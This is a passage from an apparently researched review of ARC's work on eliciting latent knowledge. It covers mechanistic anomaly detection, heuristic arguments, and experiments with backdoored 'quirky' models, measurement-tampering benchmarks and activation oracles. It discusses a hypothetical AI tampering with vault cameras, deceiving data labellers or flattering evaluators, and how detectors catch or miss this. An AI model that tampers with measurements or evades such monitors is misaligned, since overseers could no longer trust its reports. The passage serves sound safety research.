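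The argument also provides a test. It refers to two events inside the model, that the five cells appear and that nothing gets in their way. For any new pattern at the sensors, a program can check whether both events happened. If they did, a glider caused the pattern, and if not, something else did. Nobody has to understand the argument. When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that the scientists could follow the argument through the model's internals if they wanted to, but that the method should work even if they never do.

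This would avoid the worst part of ontology identification, which is that people don't know what the functions fᵢ should compute when the mismatch is messy. They would only have to describe a correlation between observations in their own terms, and an automatic search would look for its cause.

### How the threshold works

A fuller argument would list several causes of the pattern. Christiano gives gliders a rate of 0.004 per cent, coincidences 0.0001 per cent, and "acorns" 0.000001 per cent. An acorn is a small group of cells that grows over a large area and might set off both sensors. If the test accepted every cause on the list, it would misclassify coincidences and acorns as gliders.

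The scientists therefore require an argument to explain only 99.9 per cent of the effect. For each new case, they search for an argument that meets this threshold without covering the case. If they find one, they conclude that the case may not be a glider.

The arguments should explain the correlation between the sensors, not all the patterns on the list. Gliders cause only about 97.5 per cent of those patterns, so an argument would have to include coincidences to cover 99.9 per cent of them. But coincidences contribute nothing to the correlation, and gliders cause 99.975 per cent of the remaining patterns. An argument about gliders alone then meets the 99.9 per cent threshold, and the test flags both coincidences and acorns.

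ARC's general version assumes that the diamond can appear on camera for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. A set of reasons counts as "plausibly good" if

sum of its probabilities ≥ (1 − ε) · (p₁ + … + p_N),

where ε is larger than the share of training cases that come from tampering or other bad reasons. The detector raises an alarm if some plausibly good set leaves out the reason behind the new case. In this simple setting, that is possible exactly when the reason accounts for a share of ε or less of the training cases. The detector therefore responds to rare reasons, and it catches tampering only because the trainers have kept tampering rare.

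Harmless mechanisms can be rare too. Suppose a billion equally common mechanisms make objects look stable, and ε is one in a billion. Each one then looks as suspicious as tampering. The trainers could clean their data further and lower ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the usual mix of mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center considered such false alarms mild and manageable, at least when the new cases resemble the training cases.

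### Glider guns and clever defences

A glider gun is a pattern that emits one glider after another. The scientists argue that gliders arise by chance in the starting grid, so the test flags the gun's gliders even though they are real. The scientists could add examples with guns to the training data, but guns may appear only in worlds with an advanced AI that could also deceive the people who label the data.

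The SmartVault has the same problem. If nobody tried to rob it during training, the diamond normally appears on camera because nobody touched it. Suppose the AI later stops a robber with a new defence. The diamond now appears for an unusual reason, and the detector may flag the defence as it would flag tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, objected that in the typical important case we want the AI to do things for unusual reasons. Christiano wrote that an anomaly detector could be useful but would not solve ELK.

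His proposed remedy is to look for the latest common cause of several observations. A glider from a gun and a glider from the starting grid have different origins, but in both cases a single glider sets off both sensors. In the vault, the two sensors could be the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. The detector searches for an explanation that accounts for

- nearly all of the correlation between camera and plate in training,
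- the camera's reading in the new case,
- the plate's reading in the new case, and
- as little as possible of the agreement between the two readings in the new case.

If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the explanation can include that tampering affects the camera and that it affects the plate, but leave out that it makes them agree. The agreement remains unexplained, so the detector raises an alarm. If the AI has defended the diamond, the explanation must include that the defence kept the diamond safe, to account for either reading, and that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, to account for the training data. Together these explain the agreement, so the detector raises no alarm.

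If the remedy works, Christiano expects it to classify patterns at the two sensors as follows.

| What happens between A and B | Does it count as a glider? |
|---|---|
| One glider hits A and another hits B | No |
| A glider hits debris after A, and a new one forms nearby and flies to B | No |
| A glider starts to break up on debris, then a second piece of debris restores it | Probably not |
| A glider gun produced the glider | Yes, he hopes |
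| Special machinery clears the debris out of the glider's way | Yes, he hopes |

The remedy requires the detector to determine how much of a correlation an argument explains in a single case, although a correlation is a property of many cases. Christiano thought this made sense for cumulant propagation, a method that carries means, covariances and similar statistics through a network layer by layer. He didn't know whether it made sense more generally and was not sure the remedy would work.

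ARC has also considered detecting tampering by deleting parts of a plan and checking whether the predictor then predicts that the cameras will disagree. If the AI doctors only one of two cameras, only that one shows a diamond. If it carries out half of an honest defence, the diamond may disappear, but the cameras still agree. However, a robber may be trying to doctor the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's plan then lets the robber doctor some of the cameras, so an honest plan looks like tampering.

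### Arguments split into special cases

A more basic difficulty is that every new case has some property X that was rare in training, even if X is only a particular arrangement of live and dead cells. The argument about gliders then splits into two:

- Sometimes X holds, and a glider flies from A to B.
- Sometimes X does not hold, and a glider flies from A to B.

If X held for one training glider in 10,000, the argument about cases without X would still explain more than 99.9 per cent of the correlation, but it wouldn't cover the new case. The test would therefore flag the new case, and every other case in the same way.

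A preference for simple arguments might prevent this, because the split adds an unnecessary condition. Christiano thought that could work, but ARC was exploring two other remedies. First, if an argument assumes that X is false but never uses that assumption, perhaps it should also count as covering cases where X is true, because its steps still apply. Second, the detector could find one argument for the training data and consider only parts of it. If that argument never mentions X, presumably none of its parts depends on X.

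Both remedies need a precise definition of what counts as a part of an argument. The Alignment Research Center says that choosing among the parts must be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can declare any case good or bad. Whoever defines the parts also decides which differences between two cases count as a difference in cause. The method avoids defining "glider" in the model's terms, but it needs a general rule for when two events happen for the same reason.

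### Why an atomic copy is not a strawberry

Christiano applies the method to a strawberry on a plate. The correlation is that a certain shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour tend to occur together, and an argument has to explain 99.9999 per cent of it. He works out what would count as a strawberry:

- **An imitation from a laboratory** does not count, because one can explain the correlation almost completely without mentioning that people make imitations.
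- **An exact atomic copy** does not count either. It has all the physical properties of a strawberry, but they occur together because of the copying machine, which could have copied some and not others.
- **A berry from a plant with a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome** does not count, because the genes occur together for an unusual reason.
- **A strawberry that a robot picked in a field** counts, although if no robot has done this before, the verdict may depend on the remedy for glider guns.

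The origin of a strawberry matters, unlike that of a glider, because the common cause lies further back. A single glider sets off both sensors, so it explains the correlation between them whatever its origin. A strawberry's colour and flavour come from different molecules, and to explain why these occur together one has to go back to the plant and its ancestors, a history that the atomic copy lacks.

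Christiano at first thought it was a bug that the method excludes the atomic copy, but came to think this was exactly right. If he asks an AI to move him somewhere, he doesn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy at the destination. Someone who believes that a person is a pattern of information could accept the copy. Most people would probably also call the berry with the synthetic genome a strawberry, so the method is stricter than ordinary language. It is also stricter than the narrow elicitation of 2021, which left open whether a strawberry made from scratch is really a strawberry.

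A user who would have been happy with the copy loses little if the AI rejects it. But if the method rejects everything with an unusual history, the AI can't do much that is new.

### The problems that took the place of translation

All this depends on what ARC calls heuristic arguments. In a heuristic argument, unlike in a proof, one may assume that two things are independent until someone points out a connection, and further considerations can change the conclusion.

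Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near a million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If the primality of *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, the chance that both are prime would be about 0.52 per cent. They aren't quite independent, since, for example, *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is. Allowing for such connections raises the estimate to about 0.69 per cent. Mathematicians find this a convincing argument that there are infinitely many twin primes, though it isn't a proof.

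The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted arguments of this sort about neural networks, in a formal language that a computer can process. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (ARC, December 2022) divides ARC's plan for ELK into three problems.

| Problem | What a solution must provide | ARC's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Formalising heuristic arguments | A precise definition of an explanation | Significant progress within six months |
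| Finding explanations | A way to find sufficiently specific explanations of a network's important behaviour | No simple reason to think it feasible, and the main technical risk |
| Distinguishing mechanisms | A check of whether a behaviour has a particular explanation in a new case | Significant progress within six months |

Mechanistic anomaly detection combines the definition of an explanation with this check. Let f(x) be some property of the model's output for input x, such as whether the forecast shows a diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the training data. For a new input x\*, the task is to find how much of f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in training. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look normal.

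The check must also be efficient, which is the subject of the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Fermat's primality test illustrates the problem. A number *n* passes if *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder on division by *n*, for every whole number *a*. All primes pass, but a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for a different reason. Quick methods can distinguish these numbers from primes, but if none existed, rewarding correct answers could not train a network of limited size to do so. Similarly, if no feasible computation distinguishes a safe diamond from tampering, rewarding honesty will not produce an honest reporter, and a breaker needs only one coherent case of this kind.

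ARC was "tentatively optimistic" that mechanistic anomaly detection would solve ELK once researchers could find explanations for the important behaviour. Christiano said that if finding explanations were the only obstacle, ARC would have reduced ELK to "a purely algorithmic problem". The reduction would be strict, but it depends on solving every other problem, including the false alarms about glider guns and clever defences.

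He also suspected that the hardest cases for finding explanations were ones where gradient descent could not learn the direct translator even from correct labels. If so, no approach to ELK would work in those cases. This would support ARC's choice of problem, but it would also mean that changing the problem did not remove its hardest cases.

### Tests on trained models

Christiano thought existing models posed difficult problems of anomaly detection but no difficult instances of ELK, so he encouraged experiments on anomaly detection. For example, he suggested training a model to behave normally except on inputs with a secret trigger, or backdoor, and then testing whether a detector flags when the trigger is affecting the model's behavior.

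Mallen and Belrose (2023) built a similar test by training language models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 94 per cent, which means it scored a randomly chosen untruthful case as more anomalous than a randomly chosen truthful one 94 per cent of the time.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many kinds of detector on these models. Some separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none did so on every task.

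These detectors measure how far a model's internal features are from those in the training data. They don't use heuristic arguments, so their results show that a cruder method sometimes works, but not whether ARC's would. The experimenters also designed the tests so that the errors were the unusual behaviour. A detector that flags anything new would do well on such a test, but it would also reject the clever defence of the vault.

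### Criticism from a former member

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that some of a network's behaviour can't be explained from inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, and the reasons for that lie in American history. An explanation of the model must therefore include some brute facts about the data, which it leaves unexplained. But if the model's good behaviour when asked to behave well can also be treated as a brute fact, the explanation does nothing for safety.

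Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might waste computation on rediscovering gravity, which the model never knew.

Matolcsi's objection about goals bears most directly on ELK. In a world full of agents, explanations will often depend on what competent agents want. For example, we expect food in a shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi did not know how ARC would decide when such an explanation is acceptable.

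A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the agenda no longer has the first two problems in their old form. ARC now expects to explain every fact about a pure computation, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world may remain unexplained, and the search should favor simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack", over ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This is a clearer answer than ARC had in 2025, but the researcher acknowledged that ARC has worked less on data from the outside world.

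### Where the agenda stood in 2026

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure as accurately as random trials could. ARC gives an example of why this would help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ from random trials would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

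ARC has since found estimation methods that match or beat random trials for several mathematical problems and for simple networks with random weights. By late 2025 it had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. These results give ARC a standard it can fail to meet, which the 2022 work lacked. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so the results don't yet bear on how to elicit knowledge.

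The new plan also contains a version of ELK. To estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, ARC needs a detector that recognises catastrophes. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, as a thief fools the camera. ARC believes its methods can handle this problem but has concentrated on the estimates.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of the agenda by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part. He still thinks it would distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. But he says that nobody has managed to state this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't say how it would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

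Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the agenda as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, to which he gives less than even odds. He still believes that explanations would let researchers define training losses by the causes of observed regularities, and refers readers to the older work for the idea. ARC has spent little time on this use of explanations recently, because he expects finding them to be the bottleneck. ELK remains one of the intended uses of ARC's research, but ARC no longer works on it directly.

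### The forecasts of 2021

When Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021, they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it difficult. Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress within a year would qualitatively change their picture.

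The glider example and the proposal for anomaly detection appeared just before that year ended. They changed ARC's picture, since its researchers stopped comparing penalties for reporters and began to look for a theory of explanation. They are harder to call major progress towards solving ELK, because more than three years later ARC still had no precise statement of how anomaly detection would work. If the more demanding reading is right, Christiano had considered this outcome three times as likely as the alternative. The later forecast of significant progress within six months on distinguishing mechanisms looks worse.

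The 50 per cent forecast is still unresolved because ARC has neither a worst-case solution nor a proof that there can't be one. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. Christiano now gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This doesn't revise the earlier forecast, because it depends on how fast AI advances as well as on ARC's success in explaining trained networks, and a worst-case solution to ELK could exist even if ARC fails to find it in time.

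## What trained networks show about the gap between AI and human concepts

ARC's breaker needs only one coherent case to defeat a strategy, so ARC never had to show that trained networks use unfamiliar concepts or that trained reporters simulate people. Other researchers have since collected evidence on both points. The two points are separate, since a reporter may fail even on a network whose concepts are all familiar, and people may learn an unfamiliar concept that no reporter has put into words.

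### Whether networks and people come to represent the world alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data and kind of input. Under this Platonic Representation Hypothesis, these networks are all approaching a single statistical model of reality. If human minds approach the same model, messy mismatches between AI and human concepts should become rarer as AI improves, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues feared.

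*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that models' representations converge with each other and with those of the human brain as already "overwhelming", but adds that researchers do not agree on what they converge to. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions along which image networks vary internally. Some of these recurred in networks with very different designs and training goals, and they captured aspects of an image's meaning as well as simple visual statistics.

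Because researchers usually cannot match two networks unit by unit, they show both networks the same items and compare which items each one represents as similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting similarity scores can rise merely because the networks are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of items between the networks to measure how much similarity arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), overall similarity then largely stopped growing with scale. Larger networks were still more alike in which items they placed closest to a given item, but not in how close they placed them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured may therefore be accidental correlation rather than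 shared content.

Agreement about which concepts are neighbours would help with some translation. If two networks both place diamonds next to rubies and emeralds, one can probably match their representations of diamonds. But the vault's owner has to distinguish "the diamond is in the room" from "people believe the diamond is in the room". In nearly every ordinary situation, these are either both true or both false, so they may well have almost the same neighbours.

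*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The human data were 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person looked at three pictures and chose the odd one out. To get the network's choice for a set of three pictures, the researchers took the two that it represented as most similar and counted the third as the odd one out. They then looked for a short list of properties that would predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

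Two experts judged that the human properties mostly concerned what an object is or what it is for. The network's properties were more often visual (such as round, green or stringy) or a mixture of the two kinds. Four other networks showed the same visual bias.

Many of the network's properties nevertheless looked familiar. The researchers highlighted the parts of an image that mattered for a property, generated new images that maximised it, and changed the colours and shapes of objects. The results mostly fitted the labels people had given the properties. Only a direct comparison with the human properties showed that the match was approximate. A reporter that translated one of these properties as "food" could pass all three checks and still be wrong about some images.

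This is a real but mild mismatch between AI and human concepts, in an old network that learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It shows that a network can do a human task well without organising the world as people do, but not whether the gap grows or shrinks in systems that surpass people.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess offers a better test, because machines have been superhuman at it for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network. That supports the optimistic view, but the researchers were looking for concepts that people already had.

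Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the others. To see whether there were any, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent dimensions each set occupied. In two late layers AlphaZero's games occupied more, although the positions themselves were less varied by the same measure. The researchers then searched those layers as follows:

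1. Take a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and a weaker one that it considered. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the network's internal numbers at the same step of each.
2. Find the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. This favours vectors with few non-zero entries, and v stands for a concept that the better plan makes more use of.
3. Discard v if human games already contain the information in it.
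4. Discard v if examples of it do not help another AI to learn.
5. Collect positions that illustrate v and use them as puzzles.

In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks aim at a weakened black king, and most players would keep attacking by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan but the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say the concepts behind such plans are hard to name without oversimplifying. Their best attempt for this one is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

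Four of the world's top chess grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then chose its moves more often in a new set of puzzles. In the 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, one player solved none of four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four after it. The study had too few players and puzzles to determine how large the effect is.

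This experiment involves the clearest real mismatch of the experiments on trained models described here, since the concepts had no names and were missing from human games. It also bears on the premise that giving people an AI's knowledge may take far more resources than training the AI, because it shows that at least some superhuman knowledge can be taught from a handful of examples. But the procedure discarded every concept that another AI could not learn, and it could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, so the experiment does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

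The grandmasters' task also differed from the vault owner's because they learned a new concept, as in imitative generalization, whereas the owner wants an answer in terms of an old one. They also had AlphaZero to supply the right move for every puzzle, but nobody can give the right answer about a theft that no human understands.

People can learn from a superhuman system without looking inside it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, partly by abandoning traditional strategies. They learned from moves that anyone could see, so their improvement is not evidence that latent knowledge is easy to extract.

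### Probes on models that give wrong answers

Most experiments on reporters use facts that people understand but that a model conceals or gets wrong. The simplest reporter is a linear probe, which derives an answer from a weighted sum of a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In the addition problems, a model with "Bob" in its prompt calls a sum correct only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight language models on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 quirky models.

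The probes learned from easy questions with Alice in the prompt. There, a probe can fit the labels either by finding what is true or by finding what the model is about to say, much as the direct translator and the human simulator fit the same labels. Hard questions with Bob in the prompt then reveal which of these the probe has found. Mallen and colleagues measured

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

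where the floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The scores are AUROCs, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe recovered 75 per cent of the gap. With an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, it therefore scored about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89 per cent.

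The results varied a lot between datasets, and on science questions the same kind of probe recovered only 40 per cent. Contrast Consistent Search, which uses almost no labels, did worse. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. It recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but 15 per cent when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This fits Christiano and colleagues' doubts about whether consistency alone can identify the truth.

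So the probes usually found the truth, even though the labels were also consistent with something else. But the questions, such as whether a sum is right, involved no ontology mismatch. A linear probe is also too simple to build its own model of a person. It can only read off what the network already represents, which rules out the kind of human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about most.

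Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a version of the SmartVault out of short Python programs. The vault is a list that at first contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then each run some code, and three measurements check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there, because a rock of the same hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and description.

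The trainers have some simple programs in which the measurements are always right, and many more in which the measurements may be wrong, but they never learn which ones are wrong. One technique makes use of failed tampering. If the measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases, then used it to look for tampering where all the measurements agree.

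Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault, but a gap remained between them and a probe trained on correct labels. Roger and colleagues call this gap large in one part of their paper and small in another. In a second dataset, made up of stories about an AI that may fake its profits, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect. Probes trained only on the trusted stories tended to rate the fake successes above the real ones. In a third dataset, made up of code that passes its tests but may still be wrong, no technique closed much of the gap.

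Here too the hidden facts were familiar, because anyone who reads the program can define what it means for the list to contain a Diamond. The failures therefore show that a reporter can go wrong without an ontology mismatch.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in English, and writes an answer. Because it can take any question, it is much closer to the reporter that ARC described than a probe, which answers only one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions an assistant had received, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the given activations.

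They then tested the oracles on models with secrets, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. Some of the models played a game, introduced in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), in which a model gives hints about a word but never says it. An oracle named the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Other models followed encoded instructions that they would not reveal. On these, the oracle scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best such method.

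Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, up from about 5 per cent without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. The open models could answer more than 80 per cent when asked directly, but their accuracy fell to near chance when the questions were reworded as yes-or-no questions, so their activations may not have held the facts in a very usable form.

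These tests again involve hidden facts but ordinary concepts, such as trees and pizza. They show that a reporter can recover information that isn't in the text. But the oracles often guessed wrong, and they answered even when they had little evidence, because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

### Whether the reader reports its own knowledge

An oracle is a capable language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations it is given. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier readers of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. A reader with access to the activations answered 64 per cent correctly on average. The same base model did equally well when given only the text, as did a model given a reconstruction of the text made from the activations.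 Such a benchmark can't show whether the reader has learned anything about the other model's knowledge.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a model on facts about invented people, which the reader had not learned. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact, such as country of origin and favourite sport.

| Facts the model had learned | Answers from the text alone | Answers from its activations |
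|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the people's names | 15% | 33% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 1% | 4% |
| Invented people with invented countries, foods and so on | 0% | 0% |

A reader can guess Brazil from a Brazilian-sounding name without any information about what the model has learned. Li and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the facts, and accuracy collapsed. When the reader was given activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. A human simulator would behave the same way, since it infers a plausible answer from what it can see, although nobody had trained this reader to copy human judgements.

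They also reversed the test, so that the reader knew the invented facts and the model did not. The reader still gave the invented answers in an average of 27 per cent of cases. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of question had at most ten possible answers, but a reader that reported only the model's knowledge would not have given them at all.

The row with invented countries and foods comes closest to a mismatch, because the reader lacked the words it needed. The missing words only named ordinary kinds of thing, but lacking them was enough to bring the score to zero.

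The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did somewhat better on their own version of the shuffled test, perhaps because their training was more varied. But Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles made up details when pressed to be specific. The oracles could have achieved many of their apparent successes by inferring the nearby text and paraphrasing it. According to the forum version, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, about 600,000 of the million training examples required them to produce such text.

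Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Some failures were also less serious than they looked. On one test for flattery, an original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no", but its confidence in "no" distinguished the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

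Asking an oracle repeatedly also helps. In the secret-word game, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met this threshold. The method filters out random guesses but would not catch a human simulator, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Descriptions trained without human labels

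In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed human answers from the main stage of training. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. This closely resembles the most common prizewinning idea in ARC's 2022 contest, which was to reward answers that are useful to a second AI.

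ARC objected that the reporter could hide a code in its wording, but the defects researchers have reported so far are more mundane. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behavior but also adds more unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that people use the reconstruction score to judge whether a description is faithful, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had warned that nothing in the training forces descriptions to be faithful.

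The method can still bring out knowledge that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of Qwen, so it may be doing some of the inference itself.

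With longer training, scores for a book's period rose and then fell, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description can score well by repeating the original text. They also found that Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, could judge all three attributes far better from the text alone. At least for these familiar concepts, the gap between what a model can infer and what it will say seems smaller in a stronger model.

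Tools of this kind have been less useful for finding causes, which ARC's later plan depends on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three of them help predict how changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and none did better than reading the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where a change altered the behaviour.

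### Telling a model who is judging it

Evaluation-conditioned training changes how the model interprets its feedback and leaves the activations alone. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training example. When they use the model, they tell it that its evaluator is ideal, hoping the model already knows what such an evaluator would want.

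In one experiment, researchers trained a model on political articles labelled by their progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for unbiased articles. In another, they rewarded a different model for judging one-digit sums, but also for agreeing with wrong answers. A label described how suggestible the evaluator was, and in the final test it described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

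| Training | Even-handed on politics | Accepts wrong sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% |
| Without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| With shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| With correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, but shuffled labels did not, which shows that the extra text alone was not the reason. But the political model remained well below its level before the slanted training. In the experiment with sums, three of nine training runs failed to reduce the flattery. Harris and colleagues present the work as a small proof of concept.

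Both tasks use familiar concepts, and the model can presumably add one-digit numbers. The method also requires trainers to know what mistakes each evaluator makes. ARC's objection to training on ever more careful evaluators applies here, since the model may learn to imitate an evaluator who still makes some. In one-digit addition, a very careful evaluator and a perfect one give the same answers, so the experiment can't show which one the model imitates.

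### What experiments can settle about the worst case

Under the worst-case standard, failures count for more than successes. If a network clearly has latent knowledge of a fact and a reporter reliably gets that fact wrong, this is a counterexample to the strategy that produced the reporter. Success on any number of networks does not rule out failure on another. Even if a method had worked on all 96 quirky models, and these were a random sample, the failure rate among similar models could still be about 3 per cent. The sample would not provide an estimate of the failure rate among networks with stranger concepts.

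Experiments can still make the assumptions behind a counterexample more or less plausible. The work on AlphaZero shows that unfamiliar concepts exist in a trained network and that people can learn some of them. The results on convergence show that networks share more structure than their designs suggest, but not that they share the distinctions an owner would need.

Researchers have mostly tested reporters on familiar concepts because scoring a reporter requires knowing the right answers. Chess might offer a way around this problem. Researchers could train a reporter on AlphaZero's network to answer a clear human question, such as whether White will lose the queen within ten moves of best play, using only positions that grandmasters can judge. They could then test it on positions where AlphaZero's search finds the answer and grandmasters get it wrong. If the reporter made the grandmasters'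 mistakes, it would be a human simulator on a network with concepts people lack. If it avoided them, it would have translated across a real gap between the network's concepts and human ones, at least in chess. None of the studies described here runs this test.
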